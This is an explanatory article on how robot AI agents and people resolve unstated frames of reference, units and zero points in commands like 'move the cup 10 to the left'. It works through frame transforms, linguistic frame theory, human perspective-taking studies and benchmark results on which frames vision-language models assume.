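# How AI Agents Resolve Unstated Reference Frames, Units and Zero Points in Physical Instructions

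## What a physical instruction leaves out

A physical instruction is a request for a change in the physical world, such as moving a cup, raising a shelf or turning a valve. People give these instructions to each other and now also, in ordinary language, to robots that run on large AI models. Most of the instructions are incomplete. "Move it 10 to the left" includes a number and a direction, but omits whose left the speaker means, the unit, and the point to measure from. Motors need complete numbers, so a person, a program or a model has to supply the missing information before the robot moves. An agent's default is the interpretation it adopts when the instruction does not settle the matter.

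People usually fill these gaps by habit, without noticing them, but not always. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which one player, Orange, told another, Blue, to go right, and Blue asked whether that meant Blue's own right. Blue then stepped to the right to show which way that was, and Orange agreed to use the word in Blue's sense. But when Orange next told Blue to keep going left, Blue over-corrected and moved to Orange's left. The two needed eleven turns to agree on how to use "left" and "right", even though they could ask questions and watch each other move.

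### Frames, units and zero points

A frame of reference, or frame, is an origin and a set of directed axes for stating positions and directions. The origin is the point where every coordinate is zero, and the axes fix the direction in which each coordinate increases. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021), a paper on frame errors in robot software, points out that the location (1, 2, 3) is meaningless until one knows its frame. Engineers attach frames to a robot's mounting point (the base frame), its camera (the camera frame), its gripper (the tool frame) and the room, and a simple commercial robot may have as many as 81 frames. Speakers also use frames, which *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) notes can be centred on a viewer, an object or the surroundings. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) treats a phrase like "to the left of the desk" as ambiguous when its meaning changes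 with where the observer stands.

A unit is the amount that the number 1 stands for. In *Rigid-Body Motions*, a chapter of their robotics textbook, Lynch and Park (2017) give a fixed point on the page the coordinates (1, 2) in one frame and (4, −2) in another whose origin, axes and length scale are different.

A zero point, or baseline, is the place, level, time or state from which one measures a quantity or a change. It is easy to confuse with the origin of a frame. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), distinguish the two by labelling every position with both the point from which it is measured and the frame whose axes express it. In "10 cm left of the plate, by the robot's left", the plate is the zero point and the robot supplies the axes, but the robot's own origin is not used. Knowing whose left a speaker means therefore does not settle where to start measuring.

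Commands also differ in their zero point. An absolute command ("go to 20") names a value on a scale, and an incremental command ("go up by 20") names a change from the present value. Robot interfaces commonly offer both. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) prints a prompt that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model used to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The prompt lists a `goto` call that takes a position and a `move_by` call that takes a change. In *HexaShell* (2026), a system for robot coding agents, a single `goto` call does both. It is absolute when given only a position. With `by=(dx, dy, dz)`, it counts from the position the caller gives, or from the hand's current position if the caller gives none. If a command arrives twice, the second "go to 20" changes nothing, but the second "go up by 20" adds another 20.

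### One command, eight readings

A robot arm and a person face each other across a table. The robot's base frame has its origin at the arm's mounting point, with x running forward across the table and y to the robot's left. The table's centre line runs from the robot to the person along y = 0. The centre of a cup is at y = +0.20 m. Using the cup's centre is already a small default, since measuring to the handle would give a different number. The person says, "move the cup 10 to the left".

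The speaker and the robot face each other, so "left" is −y if the speaker means their own left and +y if they mean the robot's. A plain round cup has no front, so it has no left of its own. The 10 may be centimetres (0.10 m) or inches (0.254 m). The zero point may be the cup's current position, which makes the command incremental, or the table's centre line, which makes it absolute (put the cup 10 left of the middle). Two frames, two units and two zero points give eight possible readings.

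| Whose left | Unit | Counted from | Sum | Cup ends at y (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speaker's | cm | cup's present place | 0.20 − 0.10 | +0.100 |
| speaker's | inch | cup's present place | 0.20 − 0.254 | −0.054 |
| robot's | cm | cup's present place | 0.20 + 0.10 | +0.300 |
| robot's | inch | cup's present place | 0.20 + 0.254 | +0.454 |
| speaker's | cm | centre line | 0 − 0.10 | −0.100 |
| speaker's | inch | centre line | 0 − 0.254 | −0.254 |
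| robot's | cm | centre line | 0 + 0.10 | +0.100 |
| robot's | inch | centre line | 0 + 0.254 | +0.254 |

The endpoints range from −0.254 m to +0.454 m, a spread of about 71 cm. On a table 90 cm wide, an endpoint of +0.454 m puts the middle of the cup 4 mm past the edge.

Suppose the speaker meant their own left, in centimetres, from where the cup stands. A robot that gets only the frame wrong misses by 20 cm, twice the distance in the command, and that error grows with the distance. If only the unit is wrong, the robot misses by 15.4 cm, and this error also grows with the distance. If only the zero point is wrong, it misses by 20 cm, but this error depends on where the cup stands and would be just as large for a 1 cm move.

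Two readings in the table put the cup in the same place. Reading the instruction as centimetres to the speaker's left of the cup gives +0.10 m, and so does reading it as centimetres to the robot's left of the centre line. In both cases an onlooker would see the cup slide 10 cm and stop. A robot that uses both the wrong frame and the wrong zero point therefore passes this test, because its two errors cancel. If the cup starts at +0.30 m instead, the two readings give +0.20 m and +0.10 m, but a tester who always starts the cup from the same mark would never see this difference.

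Eight readings is also an undercount. The camera picture with Rao's prompt has a 2 cm grid drawn over it, and somebody looking at it could well mean ten squares, or 20 cm. Including grid squares as a third unit brings the total to twelve readings.

### Turning the speaker's left into the robot's right

A transform is the rotation and shift that convert coordinates in one frame into coordinates in another. If a point has coordinates p_A in frame A, its coordinates in frame B are

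p_B = R p_A + t

Here t is the position of A's origin in B's coordinates, and R is a rotation matrix whose columns are A's axes in the same coordinates. Lynch and Park use different letters but the same two steps, rotating the vector into the new axes and then adding the shift.

Let A be the speaker's frame, with x forward and y left from the speaker's side, and let B be the robot's base frame. On a flat table, the rotation matrix R depends only on θ, the angle from B's x axis to A's. The rows of R are (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The speaker looks straight at the robot and their x axes point in opposite directions, so θ is 180 degrees. The rows become (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and both coordinates change sign.

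For example, if the speaker's origin is 1.20 m in front of the robot, then t = (1.20, 0). A cup at (0.50, +0.20) in the robot's frame is at (0.70, −0.20) in the speaker's frame, which is 20 cm to the speaker's right. Moving it 10 cm to the speaker's left puts it at (0.70, −0.10). In the robot's frame, that is (−0.70 + 1.20, +0.10) = (0.50, +0.10), the endpoint in the first row of the table.

To follow an incremental command, the robot needs only the axes of the speaker's frame, while an absolute command also requires the frame's origin. The speaker's "10 cm left" is the displacement (0, +0.10), and applying R alone turns it into (0, −0.10), which is 10 cm to the robot's right. The shift t drops out because a displacement is the difference between two points, and both points carry the same shift. A programmer can easily make the mistake of applying the whole formula to the displacement, which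 gives (1.20, −0.10) and tells the robot to push the cup 1.2 m forward and off the speaker's side of the table.

The signs of x and y both have to flip. If a programmer changes only the sign of y to fix reversed left and right, "left" will work, but "towards me" will send the cup to the robot. Changing one sign produces a mirror image, which no rotation of a frame can produce. Lynch and Park rule it out by requiring the determinant of R to be +1, and a reflection's is −1.

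"Left" does not always become "right", either. For someone sitting at the robot's right-hand side and looking across the table, θ is 90 degrees, and 10 cm to their left is (−0.10, 0), straight back towards the robot.

### From words to motors

An agent turns an instruction into motion in four steps. It interprets the words, writes down a target in some frame, transforms that target into the robot's base frame, and converts the result into motor commands. Defaults can enter at each step, and different people are responsible for them.

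In many current systems, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, interprets the instruction. Developers pretrain it on images and text from the web, and it can then answer questions about a picture or write the code that moves a robot arm. To interpret an instruction, it has to determine whose left is meant, which unit applies and which zero point to measure from. Some of its answers come from training. For example, RoboBrain2.5, a model for robots, tends to answer from the camera's point of view unless somebody intervenes, according to the *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026).

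Some conventions come from the prompt, which can be wrong. *RHO* (2026) reprints the stock prompt of RAI, a software framework for robot agents, in which y is positive to the right. The benchmark that scored the agent used the opposite sign. An agent that followed this prompt to move a cup to the robot's left would move it to the right, even if its reasoning were correct.

Prompt writers can also forbid silent choices. The prompt in *SUN* (2026) requires every pose, orientation and translation to name its frame. It also requires distances to be positive, so the opposite direction must be written by changing the sign on the named axis (tool −z instead of tool +z). The same prompt sets a "small clearance" at 0.10 m or more and, for contact, makes the frame's origin or the object's centre the target. These are also defaults, but anybody can read them and object.

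The agent gives the target as a call to the robot's interface, which has its own frame, unit and zero point. In Rao's prompt, +X points away from the robot's base and +Y points left, as in the cup example. In *CodeActionBench* (2026) and *CoEnv* (2026), x points right and y points forward, so the cup's +0.20 on the y axis would have to become −0.20 on the x axis. Units can also be confused here. The grid labels in Rao's picture are in centimetres, while the calls take values such as `x=0.35` with no unit attached, which on a tabletop are almost certainly in metres. `move_by` takes an amount called `forward`, a word that isn't in the prompt's list of axes. It probably means away from the base, but it could mean the direction the gripper points.

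Before the robot can move the cup, it has to find it. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a coding agent passes the name of an object to Molmo 2, a VLM, which marks a point in the camera image, and a depth map turns that point into a position in space. That position is in the camera's own frame, so the software needs the transform from camera to base, which somebody has to have measured through calibration. The default assumption is that nothing has moved since then, which is wrong if someone has knocked the camera. *PhysCaP* also adds a preset offset to the position it returns, so that the gripper approaches the object before closing on it. An agent that measured 10 cm from that position would be measuring from the approach point instead of the cup.

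The last step is the motor command. Tedrake's arm reports its joint positions and takes joint positions as commands; it has no input for "left", or even for a y coordinate. Forward kinematics calculates the gripper's pose from the joint angles. To reach a target, software has to solve the reverse problem, inverse kinematics, and find joint angles that put the gripper there. Those angles are measured from a zero that a manufacturer or technician set. Nobody could tell from the final list of angles whose left the instruction meant.

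Some robots combine these steps. Developers make a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training a VLM further on robot demonstrations, most of which people recorded by steering a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that a VLA usually takes in camera images, an instruction and measurements of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of future actions. These actions may be absolute targets or changes from the current state. A study of a UR5 arm with the same main title, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), stresses that training shapes the whole path from input to motion at once, without separately engineered stages. How such a model interprets "left" presumably depends on which motions accompanied the word in its demonstrations, and no code specifies the meaning.

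The division is not strict. Kadam and Parsa also describe hierarchical VLAs, in which one model outputs a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image and another carries it out, so a person can inspect at least the subtask or path. Two Gemini 4 models, by contrast, control arms by writing and running code. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that plans the steps and calls lower-level control interfaces that the developer has declared. If one of those interfaces is a VLA, a single robot can have a written default for "left" in its prompt and an unwritten one in its controller. A programmer can read the written default, but the practical way to check the unwritten one is to give the command from more than one starting place and measure where the cup ends up.

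## Which frame people mean by left, in front and above

In "the ball left of the car", the car is the reference object and the ball is the located object. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, distinguishes three frames that languages use to express horizontal directions. A relative frame takes its directions from a viewer, an intrinsic frame from the reference object's own sides, and an absolute frame from the surroundings, such as the points of the compass.

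### Three frames around one car

This scene is adapted from *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), by Lee, Zhang and colleagues. A speaker looks at a car parked side-on, with its bonnet pointing to the speaker's left. A listener stands beyond the bonnet and faces the car. A ball lies on the car's far side. Lee and colleagues leave out the absolute frame because it causes little ambiguity, but supposing that the speaker faces north adds it. Four descriptions of the ball's position are then correct. It is behind the car for the speaker, to the left of the car for the listener, to the right of the car by the car's own sides, and north of the car by the compass.

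A robot has the reverse problem. It hears one phrase and has to pick a side of the car.

| "Put the ball ..." | Speaker's viewpoint | Listener's viewpoint | Car's own sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| in front of the car | south | west | west |
| behind the car | north | east | east |
| to the left of the car | west | north | south |
| to the right of the car | east | south | north |

The last two columns agree on "in front" and "behind" only because the listener is standing at the bonnet. A tester who tried just those two phrases could not tell which of the two frames the robot was using. For "left", the ball goes to three different sides depending on the frame.

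Levinson distinguishes relative from intrinsic frames by how many things a description relates. "The ball is in front of the chair", meaning at the chair's own front, relates a ball and a chair. "The ball is in front of the tree" also needs a viewer, because a tree has no front. "The ball is in front of me" is intrinsic, because the speaker is the reference object and has a front. A robot therefore needs the car's position and heading for the intrinsic reading of "left of the car", and the positions of the car and the viewer for the relative reading.

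Levinson treats the speaker's left and the listener's left as one relative frame with two possible viewers. Shusterman and Li, in *A framework for work on frames of reference*, criticise the scheme for merging self and other. Their criticism is sound for robots, because a robot facing a person across a table has to work out whose left the person means.

Even an object's own front depends on convention. English speakers mostly go by use, so the front of a television is the side people watch and the front of a car is the side that leads when it drives. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, go by shape. Tenbrink (2017), in *Discovering spatiotemporal concepts in discourse*, adds that an ordering such as a queue can similarly determine what counts as the front.

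Tenbrink, in *Reference frames of space and time in language* (2011), refined Levinson's scheme by also distinguishing whether the located object is inside or outside the reference object. Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *FoREST*, apply the combined scheme to different kinds of object. A car has a front and room inside, so "in front of the car" has four readings, because the located object can be inside or outside the car and "front" can be defined by the car or by the viewer. A cow has a front but no room inside, and a box has room inside but no front, so each allows two readings. A pen has neither and allows only one. The plain cup from the table-top example belongs in the same category as the box, so a robot told to put a spoon on the left of the cup could lay it beside the cup or lean it against the left wall inside.

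The wording sometimes helps identify the frame. "At the chair's left" points to the chair's own sides more clearly than "to the left of the chair" does. But speakers often leave the perspective implicit, as Tenbrink notes, and frequently the reference object too. "Move the cup 10 to the left" names no reference object. Levinson's account covers only static arrangements, so it fits "put the cup left of the plate" better than this command.

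### Giving a ball a front

A ball has no front, back, left or right of its own, so a speaker who wants something put in front of it has to assign it a front. Levinson describes three ways of projecting the viewer's axes onto such an object. A speaker can move them to the object unchanged (translation), turn them 180 degrees (rotation), or reverse front and back but keep left and right the same (reflection). In the table, x is the viewer's forward direction and y is the viewer's left.

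| Projection | Language | "In front of the ball" | "Left of the ball" | Signs of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| translated | Hausa | far side | viewer's left | +, + |
| rotated | Tamil | near side | viewer's right | −, − |
| reflected | English | near side | viewer's left | −, + |

If an English speaker and a Hausa speaker each ask for a cup 10 cm in front of the ball, the two positions are therefore 20 cm apart. Levinson compares the English version to a transparent sheet with the viewer's axes drawn on it, which the viewer flips over onto the object, but warns that this analysis of English may be wrong.

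If it is right, programmers cannot reproduce the English projection with the ordinary changes of frame, translation and rotation, because the projection is a mirror image. Seen from above, a person's sides run clockwise as front, right, back, left, but the sides an English speaker gives a ball run clockwise as front, left, back, right. If a programmer attaches a normal robot frame to the ball and reads "in front" as +x and "left" as +y, getting "in front" right will make "left" backwards, so the code has to define the direction of each word separately.

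### Regions of acceptability

Few objects sit exactly on an axis, but people still accept a word such as "in front" across a range of directions, called the region of acceptability. Lee and colleagues, following work by Carlson-Radvansky and Logan (1997), accept anything up to 90 degrees to either side of the axis, which is half the plane. Tenbrink treats half the plane as the upper limit and leaves the actual size to context. For intrinsic frames with a fixed set of sides, Levinson holds that the regions generally do not overlap. It makes no sense, for example, to say that a cat is both in front of a truck and to its left, going by the truck's own sides. If the four regions were equal, each would extend 45 degrees to either side of its axis. A cup 20 cm from a plate could then be only about 14 cm to the side of the axis and still count as "in front", compared with 20 cm under the 90-degree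 limit.

A robot can sometimes avoid choosing a frame where wide regions overlap. In the car scene, the speaker's "left of the car" is west and the listener's is north, so a ball to the north-west is left of the car for both of them. Two people who face each other across the car have no such overlap, because their lefts are opposite. The overlap also weakens tests, since a ball to the north-west would count as correct whichever of the two viewpoints the robot had used.

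Vertical words cause less trouble because gravity, the viewer's head and the top of the object usually indicate the same "up". Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin (1993) used pictures in which these three frames conflicted, and in one experiment had participants lie down so that their own "up" no longer matched gravity's. How readily people used "above" depended on the combined support from all three frames. Researchers have also tested astronauts before, during and after a space flight. On the ground, the astronauts used vertical words mainly according to gravity, but in weightlessness they relied on the axes of the head and the retina instead. Neither result is consistent with people always using the same frame.

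A robot faces this conflict when someone asks it to hold a spoon above a mug lying on its side. If gravity defines "above", the spoon belongs vertically above the mug's wall, but if the mug's own axis defines it, the spoon belongs beyond the rim. If the instruction said "over", the robot would also have to consider function. In Tenbrink's example, an umbrella is over a man because it keeps slanting rain off him, even though it is not above him.

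### Whose viewpoint speakers take

It would be natural to expect that people speak from where they stand. Schober (1993) found otherwise. Participants described the location of an object in a display of two identical circles to a partner who had the same vantage point or a different one. When the vantage points differed, according to Rogers and Fay (2016), in *Stick or Switch*, speakers took the partner's viewpoint on 90% of trials with an imaginary partner and on 81% with a partner who was present. *Perspective taking in language* offers a reason for the gap: an absent partner cannot give feedback, so the partner's own viewpoint is the safer choice. (*Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (2023) gives the comparison the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

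Tversky and Hard (2009), in *Embodied and disembodied cognition*, tested 190 students without a partner. Each student saw one of three photographs of a bottle and a book on a table and was asked, "In relation to the bottle, where is the book?" With nobody in the picture, 72% answered from their own viewpoint and 3% from the opposite side of the table. When the picture included a man sitting behind the table, 54% answered from their own viewpoint and 25% answered from his, writing "left" for a book they saw on the right. Most of the others avoided both words with answers such as "next to". It made no significant difference whether the man was looking at the book or reaching for it.

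In a second experiment, 154 students saw the reaching man and answered one of four questions. Asking where the book "is placed", or where the man places it, raised the share who took his viewpoint from 33% to 50% and cut the share who took their own from 44% to 22%. Mentioning the man in the question did not make people more likely to take his viewpoint. An instruction to a robot also concerns an action, which the robot will perform, so the effect of action wording would favour the robot's left. The analogy is loose, though, because these students were describing a photograph for an experimenter who shared their view of it.

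Galati and Avraamides (2013), in *Flexible spatial perspective-taking*, explain such shifts by proposing that each speaker estimates how hard the task is for both people and picks the viewpoint that requires the least effort from the pair. The speakers they studied said "to your right" more often when the partner's viewpoint differed from theirs by a small angle or lined up with the layout of the objects. They used their own viewpoint more often when it lined up with the layout or when the partner sat at an awkward oblique angle. The review also cites work in which speakers with good spatial skills used the partner's viewpoint more often as they discovered that the partner's skills were poor.

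Effort does not fully explain which viewpoint listeners prefer. In another series of experiments, listeners took longer to answer from a speaker's viewpoint at 135 degrees than from one at 180, but the extra time did not influence their preference.

### What people say to robots

*Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation* (Li, Scalise et al., 2016) examines how people instruct a robot that sits opposite them. The researchers showed 120 online participants pictures of 15 coloured blocks on a table with a silhouetted figure on the far side. Participants wrote how they would tell the figure to pick up a marked block. Some believed the figure was a robot and others believed it was a person, but both groups saw the same pictures. The researchers analysed 1,400 of the instructions, then gave them to 356 new participants, who saw the pictures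 without the marker and tried to click on the right block.

| Viewpoint in the instruction | Share of instructions | Correct clicks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none needed ("closest to you") | 42.1% | 80.2% | 11.4 s |
| partner's, stated ("on your left") | 24.2% | 66.2% | 16.9 s |
| needed but left open ("to the left of the yellow block") | 32.4% | 61.9% | 17.8 s |

Only 15 instructions, about 1%, stated the writer's own viewpoint. When an instruction depended on a viewpoint but didn't say whose, participants clicked correctly 18 percentage points less often and took about six seconds longer than when the wording needed no viewpoint. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between instructions that stated the partner's viewpoint and instructions that left it open, so the results don't show that speakers should always say whose left they mean.

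The design may account for part of this. The readers saw the table from the writer's side, so they had to imagine sitting on the other side to interpret "on your left". A robot sitting there would not have to do this. The writers also chose their own wording. A crowded scene could push a writer towards "left" and also make the reader's task harder, so some of the 18 points may come from the scenes rather than the wording.

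In Li and colleagues' study, writers stated their partner's viewpoint in 20.6% of instructions when they believed the partner was a robot, compared with 28.1% for a human partner. This seems to conflict with Galati and Avraamides, who would predict more help for a partner that seems less able. The two may be compatible, because Li and colleagues counted only viewpoints that the writer spelled out. A writer who used the robot's viewpoint without saying so, and typed "the block on the left", was counted as leaving the viewpoint unspecified.

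Marge and Rudnicky, in *Comparing Spoken Language Route Instructions for Robots across Environment Representations*, found that people giving robots close-range route instructions generally preferred metric instructions, which specify distances. Such instructions are a problem for a robot with the wrong frame, because its error grows with the distance in the command.

People can also misread a robot's descriptions. *Perspective-Corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human–Robot Interaction* (Liu, Xiao and Chen, 2022) describes a robot that faces a person and refers to "the block on the left of this car". The phrase fits one yellow block if the person takes the robot's viewpoint and another if they don't. Each added spatial relation multiplies the number of possible readings, so with three candidate frames, a description with two relations has nine.

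### Fixed defaults and fixed vocabularies

Li and colleagues report that most earlier work on instructing robots assumed that people always take the robot's viewpoint. In their own data, 339 of the 354 instructions that stated one person's viewpoint used the partner's, which seems to support this assumption. But a robot needs a default only for the 454 instructions that left the viewpoint open, and the coding does not record what their writers meant.

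Tversky and Hard's first experiment suggests that people who state whose viewpoint they are using can differ in their choice of viewpoint from people who don't. Among students who saw the man in the photograph and answered from either his viewpoint or their own, 28% of those who used his said so, compared with 12% of those who used their own. Of the 83 who did not say, 60 had used their own viewpoint. The gap disappeared in the second experiment, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that speakers who leave the viewpoint unstated mean the same one as speakers who state it.

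The second experiment is stronger evidence against using a fixed default. Leaving out the neutral answers, a program that always assumed the describer's own viewpoint would have been right about 57% of the time for questions that didn't mention action and about 31% of the time for questions that did. A program that always assumed the man's viewpoint would have been right for the rest. All the questions were about the same photograph and differed only in wording.

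A default that depends on the situation should therefore do better than one fixed rule. The human studies suggest it should depend on who is going to act, the angle between the two people, whether the reference object has a front, and what the speaker believes the robot can do. Liu and colleagues partly do this. Their robot estimates the probability of each frame, updates the estimate, and uses it to predict which object a listener would pick for each possible phrase. Their approach still depends on good estimates of people's preferences, which they call its biggest obstacle.

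Some professions avoid the problem by agreeing on an intrinsic frame in advance. On a ship, port is the left side for somebody facing the bow, and it stays port when a sailor turns round. Doctors speak of the patient's left, which is on the doctor's right when the two face each other. Speakers of a whole language can also avoid the problem by using an absolute frame. Levinson reports that Tzeltal and many other languages use absolute frames where European languages would use a viewer's left and right, and that perhaps a third of all languages lack some familiar notions such as left and right.

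Ships and patients have a front that fixes their left and right, but a cup does not. Instructions for objects on a table can instead refer to "the robot's left" or name each edge of the table, such as the window side and the door side. People can also use landmarks, and 42% of the instructions in Li and colleagues' study did so without any prompting. That wording can still be incomplete. One instruction in the study was to pick up "the closest green block", which does not depend on anyone's left or right but does not say what the block should be closest to.

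## Which frame AI models assume when none is stated

People do not share one default frame, so any default a model adopts will sometimes differ from what the speaker meant. It is therefore worth measuring both which frame a model uses when the instruction names none and whether it can use another frame when the instruction names one. If a model assumes the camera's viewpoint but switches reliably on request, a developer can change its default with a line in the prompt. A model that cannot switch can put a cup on the wrong side even when the speaker says "my left".

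### A ball that circles a car

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), the source of the car scene in the previous section, reports a test called COMFORT that covers both questions. The nine VLMs tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, but few later tests separate the two questions as clearly.

In the rendered scenes, a basketball moves around an object with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a laptop, in steps of 10 degrees, so one lap gives 36 images. The object faces left or right in the picture, and a woman in the scene faces right. For each image, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the basketball is to the left of the car. Each question had four versions, one that named no viewpoint and three that named the camera's, the woman's or the car's. With four directions, 20 arrangements of objects and five variants of each, the full set has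 57,600 questions. A smaller set of 720 questions used two balls, neither of which has a front.

Seventeen of the 36 positions lie strictly inside the half-plane that counts as "left", so a model that always answers yes scores 17/36, or 47.2%. Three of the nine models scored exactly 47.2% when the question named the camera's viewpoint, which suggests that they always answered yes. Accuracy alone would not reveal any spatial knowledge these models had.

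The researchers therefore worked from probabilities. They took the model's probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together, then rescaled the values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They compared the result, p, with a target that depends on θ, the angle between the ball and the centre of the direction in question:

error = √( mean of (p − (1 + cos θ)/2)² )

The target is 1 when the ball lies exactly to the left, 0.5 when it is 90 degrees away from that and 0 on the opposite side. The researchers computed the error for each candidate frame, and the frame with the lowest error best fits the model's answers. Multiplied by 100, the error is 0 for answers that match the target exactly. Those answers would have an error of 50 against a frame at right angles to the one the model used, and about 71 against the opposite frame. Random answers had an error of 46. GLaMM, one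 of the three models with 47.2% accuracy, had an error of only 23 in the camera's frame, so its probabilities varied with the ball's position even though its yes-or-no answers did not.

When the question named no viewpoint, six of the nine models gave answers that best fitted the camera's frame. The other three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference and often misreported which objects were in the picture. InternLM-XComposer2 had the clearest default, with an error of 16 in the camera's frame, 54 in the object's own frame and 51 in the woman's. GPT-4o's errors in the same three frames were 35, 51 and 51, but its default depended on the word. For "left", its error was 35 in the camera's frame and 59 in the object's. For "behind", the errors were 38 and 37, so it had almost no default, which a developer who tested only left and right would have missed.

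COMFORT also tests whether a model contradicts itself. A ball to the left of another ball is not to its right, so the probabilities of "yes" for the two words should add up to 1. If a model gives 0.9 to "left" and 0.4 to "right", the sum is 1.3 and the inconsistency is 0.3. The score is the root mean square of these inconsistencies over all positions. GPT-4o did not score significantly better than random answers, although it was right about 89% of the time on the two-ball questions. Both results are possible if GPT-4o was nearly certain of most answers, because a confident mistake shifts the sum by 1. With one answer in nine wrong, about a fifth of the pairs would contradict each other, which would give a score of about √0.2, or 0.45, compared with 0.44 for random answers.

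This test needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on instructions whose intended frame nobody recorded. Passing it does not show that the model's frame is correct, since a model that always reversed left and right would also pass.

### English conventions in Tamil and Hausa

The two-ball scenes test how a model projects a viewer's axes onto an object with no front. When the prompt named the camera's viewpoint, the same six models followed the English pattern, in which "in front" means the side nearer the viewer and "left" means the viewer's left. GPT-4o's error was 27 for this pattern, called the reflected projection, against 50 for the translated projection and 56 for the rotated one.

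The researchers then asked GPT-4o the questions in 109 languages. Nearly all the answers fitted a viewer's frame better than the object's own frame, and the results in Tamil and Hausa were similar to those in English.

| Language | Projection speakers favour | GPT-4o's error for it | GPT-4o's error for the English one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | reflected | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Tamil | rotated | 55.2 | 40.4 |
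| Hausa | translated | 53.0 | 41.0 |

A robot with this default would put a cup on the near side of the ball for a Hausa speaker who wanted it on the far side. The evidence is weaker than the number of languages suggests. The researchers used machine-translated questions and only four positions of the ball. Most of their reference objects, like the car, have their own front, so a speaker might not project a viewer's axes onto them at all. Hausa also permits the English reading of "front", though its speakers favour it less. The researchers suspect that the English pattern comes from training on machine-translated captions, which would carry English habits into every language, but they did not test this.

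### When 50% does not mean guessing

Accuracy fell to about chance when the question specified a viewpoint other than the camera's. Averaged over the four directions, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time from the camera's viewpoint, 53% from the object's and 49% from the woman's. Even naming the camera's viewpoint could lower accuracy. InternLM-XComposer2 was already using that viewpoint, but its accuracy dropped from about 93% to 86% when the question named it.

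Scores near 50% could result from guessing or from using the camera's frame throughout. The object and the woman both face sideways, so their frames lie at right angles to the camera's. A model that ignores the words "from the woman's viewpoint" and uses the camera's left would therefore still answer 18 of the 36 positions correctly. GPT-4o's 78% from the camera's viewpoint makes this more plausible than guessing. If the woman had faced the camera, the same habit would have got only 2 of 36 left-or-right answers correct, which is far below chance.

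Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, varied that angle. They showed four OpenAI models a room from above, with a person standing in it and a number or letter on the floor, and asked whether the symbol was on the person's left or right. Guessing would give 50%. When the person's orientation was within 45 degrees of the viewer's, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59%, 44% and 19% as the person turned to face the opposite way. Because 19% is far below chance, GPT-4o must have been giving the viewer's left and right in most of those cases.

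Two models that reason before answering, o3 and o4-mini, had a different pattern. o4-mini scored at least 80% when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, but about 65% at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think such models use a shortcut, swapping left and right whenever the person faces them, instead of working out the person's view. This shortcut would work for a robot's user sitting across the table but not for one sitting at the robot's side.

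The same researchers gave the models instructions from a director on the far side of a grid of objects. The director asked for "the leftmost" or "the rightmost" item, either "from your point of view" or "from my point of view". The models did worse when they had to use the director's left and right, whether the grid was given as a picture or as text, so trouble reading the picture cannot explain the whole difference.

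### Choosing a frame or copying a word

FoREST, by Premsri and Kordjamshidi, uses text without pictures in its main test. For example, a model is told that a cat is to the right of a dog and that the dog faces the camera, then asked for the cat's position from the camera's perspective or the dog's. The 1,528 sentences in the ambiguous split do not specify whose perspective applies or, if the reference object is a container, whether the other object is inside it. The number of possible readings depends on whether the reference object has its own front (like a cow), can hold things (like a box), both (like a car) or neither (like a pen). In the clear split, 2,824 sentences allow one reading each, mostly because of added words such as "from the dog's perspective" or "inside".

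If the camera is south of the dog and looking north, the camera's right is east. The dog faces south, so its right is west. The cat is therefore to the east if the sentence meant the camera's right, or to the west, on the camera's left, if it meant the dog's right.

| Whose right the sentence meant | Answer from the camera's perspective | Answer from the dog's perspective |
|---|---|---|
| the camera's | right | left |
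| the dog's | left | right |

Premsri and Kordjamshidi print the two answers in the camera column the other way round, apparently by a slip.

In both rows, the answer to one of the questions repeats the word in the sentence. For reference objects like the cow, Qwen2-72B, a language model from Alibaba, took the relative reading 96.6% of the time when the question named the camera's perspective, and the intrinsic reading 90.6% of the time when the question named the object's. The model may have chosen the frame that matched each question, which would be sensible, but copying "right" from the sentence into the answer would have produced the same figures.

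The clear split separates the two explanations because the viewpoint is explicit in each of its sentences. When the sentence and the question shared a viewpoint, Qwen2-72B scored 94.5% for the camera's viewpoint and 89.3% for the object's. It scored 35.2% when the sentence used the object's viewpoint and the question used the camera's, and 28.7% in the reverse case.

Pure copying would score 100% in the first situation and 25% in the second. The 25% is an average over the four ways the object can face. When the object faces sideways, copying is always wrong. When it faces the camera, copying is right for "front" and "behind" but wrong for "left" and "right", and when it faces away, the reverse is true. Qwen2-72B's scores are close to what copying with a few successful conversions would produce, so the 97% and 91% are poor evidence that it has a default frame. Copying also explains its high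 marks on the ambiguous split, where any valid reading counts as correct and a copied word is always valid.

Premsri and Kordjamshidi propose Spatial-Guided prompting, in which the model, before answering, writes down whose perspective the direction word uses, whether one object is inside the other, roughly how far apart they are, and which frame applies. The prompt includes four handwritten examples. On clear sentences that used the camera's viewpoint, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 98% when the question used the same viewpoint. When the question switched to the object's viewpoint, accuracy fell from 53% to 49%. The method helps a model identify the frame, but GPT-4o still had trouble converting from one frame to another.

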